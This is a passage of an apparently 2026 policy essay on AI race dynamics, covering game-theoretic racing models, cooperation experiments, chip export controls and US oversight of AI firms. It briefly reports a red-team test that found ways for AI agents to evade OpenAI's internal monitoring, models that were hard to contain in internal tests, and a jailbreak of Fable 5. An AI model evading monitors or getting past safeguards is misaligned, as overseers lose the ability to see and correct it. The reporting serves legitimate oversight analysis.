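This supports reducing enmity as much as reducing the number of teams, since the risk depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Keeping all five teams and lowering enmity from 1 to 0.4 would also bring the risk down to 50 percent.

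### What a lead buys

The argument for a lead gets more support from the version in which every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

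s ≤ Δ/e.

If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows the leader a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 allows it complete safety. When the top two teams are nearly tied, the winner takes hardly any precautions.

The next table applies the paper's formulas with µ at 1. It averages over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
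|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay in front. This effect, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard, is a problem for anyone who wants companies to disclose their progress.

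Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If µ is 10, so that capability matters far more than cutting corners, e is 1, and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### What later models revised

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so none can respond to another's caution. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep developing until each decides to stop for good, and the danger grows as they advance. It eventually becomes high enough that a firm would stop if its rival advanced no further. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and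 stop too. The same reasoning holds with more than two firms.

In this model, information can make a race safer, and extra players need not make it worse. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, the firms may race until disaster strikes. They will certainly do so if each thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic that never stops. The last case is closest to the view that no promise can be relied on, but it gives little support for racing, because the race ends in disaster for both firms.

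More transparency is not always better, because at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives stronger support to the case for fewer players. It models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months and carry a risk of about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results depend on those assumptions.

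Each additional company makes the others race harder, as long as extra companies don't add to the industry's total danger at a given level of research. If only one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. A company that followed Sacks's advice would therefore achieve much less than a rule that applied to every company.

Gan also finds a remedy that doesn't depend on a lead. If every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some work secret. Foreign rivals would also read what they published, which a government determined to stay ahead would be unlikely to accept.

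Another way to calm a race is to make the prize smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with a promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profit. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race if the winner's advantage is large enough, however terrible the shared catastrophe would be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a bad enough catastrophe makes both states pause.

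### Would a leader use its lead for safety?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader slows down as much as it can without risking losing the race, because it gains nothing by winning sooner. But a real company earns money sooner if it releases a model earlier, and a government may want a larger margin in case it has underestimated its rivals. Trump's stated aim is to keep the lead, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to slow down and let it shrink.

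The leader must also be ahead of its nearest competitor, whatever that competitor's nationality. In autumn 2026 the two best American models were almost level, and the best Chinese model was well behind them. Suppose, in the formal model's terms, that one American company is 0.1 ahead of another and 0.5 ahead of China. If e is 1 for everyone, the leader can raise its safety only to 0.1 without risking its lead, and pushing China further back would not change that limit.

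The American companies could use their full lead over China for safety only if they cared much less about losing to one another than about losing to China. If e were 0.2 between them and 1 between them and China, both gaps would allow a safety level of 0.5. Otherwise, the government would have to restrain all the companies together. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed, so under Gan's model the race would go on as before.

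Supporters of staying ahead can answer that the United States has room to slow down. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that America's real advantage is its computing power for AI, about nine times China's, rather than its lead of a few months in research. The US could limit the computing power that companies spend on research and use the rest to run existing models. Even if China matched the best American model, American companies could run many more copies.

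Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that this gives enough time. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

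Parrack and Lifland are partly talking about different leads. More chips help a country use AI widely in its economy and armed forces, but they may offer little protection if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage. Chinese models trail by only about seven months despite the difference in computing power, so a lead could allow a short slowdown but probably not one lasting the many years that Lifland wants.

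### Denying chips to rivals

The American government can try to lengthen its lead by slowing China. Buchanan and Collins call China's inability to make large quantities of advanced chips its "one devastating disadvantage," which American export controls made worse.

Chinese companies partly got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*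 (The Business Times, 2026). The US government could still grant licenses, so the loss may not be complete. But Moonshot has China's best model, so a delay there would affect the country's position at the frontier.

Critics doubt that denial works. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025) argues that China's AI industry boomed despite ever-tighter controls, that smuggling gave it the computing power it needed, and that it would probably soon make its own chips. Evidence since then is less favorable to this view. Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does, and Moonshot fears losing the chips it rents, which implies that it could not easily replace them.

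The institute makes a stronger argument when it warns that the controls alienated American allies, who began looking for local alternatives. Denial may therefore add players rather than remove them, as may a pause that two countries agree to in private.

A lead also depends on more than chips. Buchanan and Collins note that China produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and that spies who steal a model's weights save their country the cost of training it. They want the American government to help companies with power supplies, foreign talent and security. In return, the companies would help the government use AI.

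Another objection is that a country pushed further behind may take greater risks. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard may race even when the leader pauses, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less capable teams also choose less safety. When two teams know only their own capabilities and the enmity between them (e) is 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, while a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1.

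In that model, however, the more capable team always wins, so the weaker team's recklessness never causes a disaster. A supporter of denial could conclude that the controls should be strict enough to put China out of the race. Getting this wrong would be dangerous, because partly effective controls could leave China close enough to win by cutting corners.

### Does denial use up goodwill?

A reciprocal bargain needs some trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

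The formula for a leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the follower's enmity, or how badly the follower wants the leader not to win. Greater enmity could therefore cancel the benefit of a longer lead. Suppose chip controls increase the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but also make China more afraid of an American victory, so that its enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The leader's safety would be 0.5 both before and after the controls.

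Some Chinese commentators already see a slowdown as part of the same contest. An article by the account Dixian Siwei (2026), *我们不能被硅谷"AI刹车论"吓住* ("We must not be scared by Silicon Valley's 'AI braking' talk"), argues that a country that is behind would never catch up if it slowed down. It describes international coordination, outside audits and binding standards as ways of writing the existing ranking into law. China has more reason to see a joint pause this way when the American lead is larger.

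Defenders of the controls argue reasonably that reciprocity also requires something to withhold. China values access to chips, and the United States could loosen or tighten that access in response to China's actions. But a sanction that continues whatever the other side does gives it no reason to cooperate. To use the November rule in a bargain, Washington would have to tell Beijing what restraint would earn more chips, and then supply them.

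### Merging projects

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter left most of the details to case-by-case agreements.

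A national merger would put a country's best researchers and chips into one project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to win the race to develop AGI. A single American project could also proceed more cautiously if no American rival was close behind. This is consistent with work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), cited by Gan, which finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts them toward speed.

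But a national merger does not end the race between countries. If five equally hostile teams merged into one American and one Chinese project, the chance of disaster would still be 50 percent in the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. China might take an American Manhattan Project as proof that the United States meant to dominate it. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would raise the risk of war, and would undermine democracy by giving a few people control of enormously powerful AI.

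An international merger would also remove the competition between countries. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organization allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would need more trust than a pause, since the United States and China would have to share their best methods and agree on who controlled the result. Each would also have to check that the other had no secret project. People who reject reciprocity because promises are unreliable therefore have little reason to expect rivals to agree to a merger.

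A common speed limit for a country's AI companies would bring much of the safety benefit of merging them without putting all the country's AI in one organization. It would also let the country use its lead for safety, but the government would have to be willing to impose the limit and able to enforce it.

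## Whether people cooperate less in larger and nested groups

Each view of who should bargain over AI depends partly on how people behave when more of them have to cooperate. The formulas for large groups show only which bargains players could keep. To see what people actually do, experimenters can change the number of players in a game and compare the results. Most of their subjects are students playing for a few pounds, so these experiments are better at testing whether group size affects cooperation than at predicting what a government will do.

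### Sellers who cannot talk

In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) compared experimental markets with two, three, four and five sellers. Each subject played a company and chose how much to produce without communicating with the others. The companies would all earn more if they all limited production.

Suppose the price is 100 minus the sellers' total output, and production costs nothing. Two sellers earn 1,250 each if they produce 25 each, and about 1,111 each if they compete. Five sellers earn 500 each if they share the same total output of 50, and 278 each if they compete. The group of five therefore gains proportionally more from restraint. But by overproducing for one round, a seller could earn 80 percent more in the group of five, compared with only 12.5 percent more in the group of two.

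Pairs of sellers in the experiment produced less than competing sellers would, so they colluded to some extent without communicating. Larger groups competed harder and tended to produce more than theory predicts for self-interested sellers. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the results of earlier experiments and added two of their own with 368 participants. They found that collusion fell when the number of sellers rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

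### What talking changes

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers. In each round, the sellers named prices from 0 to 100, and the seller with the lowest price served all 300 simulated customers. As in the earlier pricing example, a seller who undercut the others could take the whole profit.

Most markets ran for 29 rounds without communication and then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each. Subjects knew that after round 20 of each phase, the game would continue with a probability of 5/6, which works like a discount factor of about 0.83.

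| Sellers | Lowest d at which a high price can hold | Average price without talk | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

In theory, four sellers could have kept the price at 100 without talking, but their price averaged 6. Theory also predicted that eight sellers would fail even if they could talk, but with talk their price averaged 55, although it fell as the rounds went on. This suggests that larger groups fail partly because they struggle to agree on a plan, even when a workable one exists.

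Communication raised prices most in markets with four sellers, because two sellers could raise prices somewhat without it. *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* reports a similar experiment in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and found no significant difference between markets with two, four and six sellers once the sellers could write to one another.

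The benefit of talking also lasted after it stopped. In four-seller markets that had chat in the first phase but not the second, the average second-phase price was still 67, against 6 in markets that had not yet talked. If AI companies behaved similarly, a limited period of legal talks might help them pace development long afterward.

Large groups rarely recovered once cooperation slipped. When the price had fallen below 99, pairs of sellers who could talk got it back to 100 in the next round 19 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for groups of four and 1 percent for groups of eight. Fonseca and Normann note that experiments do not clearly support Barrett's worry about renegotiation, and that in one experiment sellers reached more price agreements when they could renegotiate.

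These sellers all saw every price at the end of each round, an advantage that AI developers lack. Talk may achieve less when a company can promise restraint while hiding its best model.

### When each contribution helps everyone

Public-goods experiments model restraint that benefits the whole group. In *Cooperation in small groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) gave 364 students 20 tokens each per round for ten rounds. Students could keep a token, worth 1 to them, or give it to the group, which paid every member either 0.3 or 0.75, depending on the version. The table shows the average share of tokens that students gave to the group.

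| Return to each member | 2 people | 3 people | 4 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 72% | 55% | 65% | 49% |
| 0.3 | – | – | 11% | 23% |

The two blank cells are groups in which a gift would have returned less than the token was worth, even counting everyone's share.

Larger groups cooperated more than smaller ones when the private return was low and less when it was high. With a return of 0.75, groups of every size began by giving between 71 and 77 percent of their tokens, but giving fell faster in larger groups. With a return of 0.3, groups of eight began by giving 52 percent and groups of four 40 percent. By the last round, both gave almost nothing.

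Nosenzo and colleagues think that group size has two opposing effects. A gift does more good in a larger group, which encourages people to give. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who gives nothing, and many people stop giving when they see that. When most people already give, the encouraging effect can't increase giving much, so the discouraging effect dominates.

The decline with a return of 0.75 is uneven, because groups of four gave more than groups of three. The difference between groups of two and eight is statistically strong, but the difference between groups of two and four could be due to chance. *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?* (Artinger and Vulkan, 2016) reports an online experiment with groups of 4 to 100, in which overall cooperation hardly changed with group size.

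In all of these comparisons, each member's private return stayed the same as the group grew. To see what happens when a benefit is split among more people, we can compare groups in which a token produced about the same total. Three people who each got 0.75 from a token (2.25 in total) gave 55 percent. Eight who each got 0.3 (2.4 in total) gave 23 percent. In another experiment that Nosenzo and colleagues review, sixty people who each got 0.04 (also 2.4 in total) gave 20 percent.

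The comparison is rough because the sixty-person groups were studied in a different laboratory, but it fits the theory that cooperation falls most when each added member makes the others' restraint matter less.

### More players with the same temptation

In many experiments, adding players also changes what a player can gain by defecting. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) kept that gain constant. In their basic game, everyone got 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector got 18 and a lone cooperator got 6, regardless of group size.

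Subjects played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average, and subjects could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. In theory, full cooperation was equally stable at every group size, but subjects cooperated less in larger groups.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about what the other players will do. Each extra player is one more who might not cooperate. This was also one of Oye's reasons for expecting trouble in larger groups.

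In another version, players could choose any level of cooperation between none and full, and people cooperated much less than when they had only two options. This could also be a problem for pacing, because a company can slow down by any amount. Rivals could take Anthropic's 14-day wait as the most they need to match. A rule with a clear line, such as no training runs above a certain size, might be easier to follow.

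Large groups cooperate least when people cannot tell whom they are dealing with. In *Money and trust among strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013), subjects had repeated chances to help an anonymous partner at a cost to themselves, hoping that someone would later help them. They helped 71 percent of the time in pairs but 28 percent of the time in groups of 32, where partners kept changing, although the payoffs from cooperating were the same and full cooperation was possible in theory.

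The experiment probably overstates the problem for AI, because rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or the US and Chinese governments, know who they are dealing with. It is more relevant to anonymous developers who build on open-weight models.

### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests a game much closer to AI development, though with only two players. They recruited people online, and 340 completed the experiment, each playing as a company against one rival.

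In every round, the two companies chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. Safe work moved a company one step forward and unsafe work moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe work also paid more at once:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Company works safely** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Company works unsafely** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, there was a 20 percent chance after each round that the computer would end the race, so nobody knew in advance which round would be the last. The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100, and companies tied for first shared it.

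A winner that had worked unsafely might lose everything, including the prize. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. For example, a winner that had worked unsafely in four of eight rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser kept its small earnings no matter how often it had worked unsafely.

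People chose unsafe work 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han had expected more caution at 90 percent than at 60. They had also expected people's taste for gambling, which they measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

The rival's last move mattered more. The odds that a player chose unsafe work were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players seem to have reciprocated, which can spread unsafe work as easily as safe work.

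The effect of falling behind is less certain. When both players had just worked safely, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe work, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Only the winner bears the risk in this game, so it cannot show whether people would be more careful if one company's mistake could ruin both.

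### Language models with three, four and five companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race with up to five companies. In their version, the companies share a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and safe work costs 1. Two companies that both work safely earn 1 each, as in the human game. Five companies lose 0.2 each if they all work safely and earn 0.8 each if they all work unsafely. Adding companies therefore added rivals and also made safe work less profitable.

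Two small OpenAI models played the larger races, and in each race copies of just one model ran every company. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe work. The two-company figures come from a separate set of races.

| Model | 2 companies | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as companies joined. GPT-5.4-nano's behavior changed sharply between two and three companies, but the larger races also had longer instructions and different payoffs, so we can't tell how much of any change came from the number of companies. No comparable experiment has tested people in the larger races.

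The models are a poor substitute for people. In the first five rounds of two-company races, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe work about as often as people did (54 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent), but they responded to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each choice from the state of the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of what the program relied on when predicting people's choices and 7 percent when predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

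Other models were far from the human average. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. Each model also behaved much more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns, people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

Describing a company's executive in the instructions as willing to take risks, instead of cautious, raised the models' unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Some models may not follow the game at all. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the new position after a move only 22 percent of the time.

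Experimenters can use models to test a design cheaply before they pay people to play it. But one model playing five companies is closer to a single player making five companies' decisions than to five independent rivals, so such a test cannot show how differences between people affect a larger group.

### From students to governments

The human experiments also have limits. The students in Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment earned about £12 on average, and those in Fonseca and Normann's about £14, for an hour or less. They were anonymous to one another, could not impose sanctions, and had no domestic constituency to satisfy. The cooperation rates in these experiments can't be used to estimate how often eight AI developers would cooperate.

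The direction of an effect may be more reliable than its size. If people cooperate less in larger groups even when the temptation is the same, the cause is probably that people generally find it hard to predict others, and officials and executives do too. But experience may reduce this difficulty. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites a study in which pairs of sellers colluded more often than groups of three, though the difference was not statistically significant among managers.

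Large stakes could make cooperation more or less likely. A government that fears a catastrophe has far more reason to be careful than a student who might lose a few pounds in an experiment, but it also has far more reason to worry about being the only one that holds back. Experiments cannot recreate a decisive strategic advantage or a danger to everyone alive, so they cannot settle whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

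Governments and companies are also groups, and psychologists have repeatedly found that groups playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other compete more than individuals do, partly because members expect the worst of the other group. Experiments between individuals may therefore overestimate how much states would cooperate.

### Loyalty to an inner group

An engineer at an American AI company belongs to the company, to the American industry and to the wider group of people whom AI might endanger. The Israeli psychologist Gary Bornstein studied loyalties like these using games between two small groups.

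Suppose two groups have three members each, and each member has a token worth 2. A member can keep the token or give it to the group, which then pays 1 to each of its members, including the giver. Giving costs the member a net 1 but brings the group 3 in total. In the competitive form of the game, it also takes 1 from each member of the other group. If all six players give, each ends up with nothing instead of the 2 they would have had if everyone had kept their tokens.

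In 1994, Bornstein and Meir Ben-Yossef found that people gave more to their own group in a contest of this kind than in a similar dilemma within a single group with no rival, although each gift in the contest left the six players poorer overall.

In 2008, Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv offered players another option, which helped their own group just as much without hurting the other. Players gave almost exclusively through this option. When members of a group could talk beforehand, they gave more to each other but did not attack the other group more.

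American AI companies have similar options. They could share methods for keeping dangerous models secure, which would not harm China, or pool their chips to get ahead of it. The 2008 experiment suggests that people who want to help their own side do not necessarily want to hurt the other. But in the experiment, the harmless option helped the group as much as the harmful one did. Officials who expect a decisive strategic advantage from winning would not consider a shared safety program as good.

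In other experiments, a small group sits inside a larger one. Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran such a game in six countries and published the study in 2009. Each player belonged to a local group of 4, which was part of a world group of 12. The table shows what one token was worth.

| What the owner does with the token | Value to the owner | Total for the local group | Total for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
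| Keeps it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives it to the local group | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives it to the world group | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

Local loyalty helps the whole if people would otherwise have kept their tokens, but harms it if they would have given them to the world group. Many players gave something to the world group, and people in more globalized countries tended to give more.

That game was not repeated. In a 2014 experiment with a repeated game, Gerlinde Fellner and Gabriele Lünser found that people first tried to cooperate in the larger group when it was the more productive one. Their efforts soon broke down, and they cooperated in the smaller group instead. A global agreement to slow down AI could collapse in the same way, while companies within each country continued to share safety methods with each other.

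Bigoni, Camera and Casari, in *Partners or Strangers?*, found a similar retreat when they let people choose between a lasting partnership and a larger group of strangers that could earn more. Most were reluctant to join the larger group, and cooperation collapsed among those who did. It survived only where people came to use worthless tokens as money, paying strangers for help and helping strangers who paid them. A token lets someone reward a stranger without knowing or trusting them. Published inspection results could partly serve the same purpose for AI companies in different countries, by giving each a reason to hold back that does not depend on loyalty.

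## Whether governments can hold AI firms to a bargain

A bargain between Washington and Beijing depends on how well each government can control its own companies. People who want the two governments to negotiate alone take that control for granted, while those who want bargaining at home and abroad together expect control to be harder but still rely on it. A government may not know what its companies are doing, or may be unable or unwilling to stop them.

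### A model withdrawn in one evening

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer networks. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

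According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, even though the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. The administration accused Anthropic of "recklessness," and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says the method unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method exposed only routine defensive work, and much weaker models could produce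 the same results.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Fortune (2026) reported. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. He added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep its word (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This was a small repeated game between a government and a company, with a clear penalty for defection.

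The US government can therefore take a leading model off the market within hours, without a new law. But an export license applies only when something passes to a foreigner, so Anthropic could have gone on training a stronger model with its American staff, although losing its foreign staff would have slowed it down.

The government's legal authority was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce might reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers. But three earlier department opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. A bill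 in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which it seemed to assume it already had. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. If Washington promised Beijing to use this power against American companies, Beijing could not be sure that an American court would allow it.

Beijing also might not know when Washington had used it. Commerce sends such letters privately, and this one became public because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warns that one-off private orders leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Such orders would do little to reassure a foreign government that all American companies faced the same limits.

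Officials can also get firms to cooperate by asking. The White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI first gave the model only to vetted partners. Sacks objected that restricting access to American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A company has good reason to accept such a request when it expects to need the government's goodwill, and less reason when complying would mean losing the lead.

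### What Washington can see

The American government used to require more information from AI companies than it does now. President Biden's 2023 executive order told them to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than nearly any model at the time had used. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In his executive order of June 2, 2026, Trump only asks companies to share their most advanced models, for up to 30 days before release. An earlier outline allowed 90 days, and the final text rules out any requirement for a license or advance approval (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had refused to sign a previous version on May 21 because he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead.

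Under this arrangement, the government learns about a model when a company is nearly ready to sell it. But Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did that, the pre-release review would never happen, even if the model was designing its own successor.

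Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, admitted in his answer to the September calls for pacing, "I don't see what you see in the lab" (quoted in MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Other officials may see more, since the Commerce Department has a center that tests models, but the center tests what companies give it.

Companies do not always see what happens in their own laboratories. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its AI agents. Two researchers with deep access found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error and its capabilities may improve quickly. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every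 such run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

These gaps compound in an international agreement. Suppose a company notices 80 percent of the serious breaches by its own agents and reports 80 percent of those to its government, which passes on 80 percent of those reports to the other country. The other country then learns of only about half of the serious breaches, even though everyone involved is fairly honest.

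Deliberate concealment is a separate problem. Anthropic warned in its June essay on self-improving AI that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The warning about concealment is more convincing for what the chips are doing than for where they are. The largest data centers need as much electricity as a city, so a government could find them if it looked. But it would need the company's records, or inspectors inside, to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers.

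### Laws that stop at release

Several American states require more disclosure from AI developers than the federal government does. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that his company supported. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It also requires them to give the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which few other laws do. But fines are limited to $1 million per violation, and the reports go to state officials who have no part in negotiations with China.

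In the same essay, published in June, Amodei asked Congress for much stronger rules. Outside evaluators would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes.

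The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give the government more modest powers. Politico published it on October 16. The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would need no license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A company that publicly supports strong regulation may still prefer weaker rules when it drafts the details.

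The US government can also investigate AI firms under existing consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

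The Federal Trade Commission usually pursues companies that mislead the public. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. By the same reasoning, the commission could pursue Anthropic for breaking its promise of a 14-day wait. That would make voluntary pledges more believable, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that had promised nothing could race as before.

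| American measure | What it covers | Could it limit training? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Models that companies offer for review | No |
| Export license letter | Access by foreigners | Only by keeping foreign staff away from a model |
| California's disclosure law | Safety plans, incidents and some internal risks | No |
| Consumer-protection law | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Only if a company breaks its own promise |
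| Amodei's June proposal | Release of large models | Not directly |

A pause would need a legal limit on what companies may train, and none of these measures provides one. Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period comes closer, because it would restrict what a company does with a model inside its own laboratory.

### Whether Washington wants to

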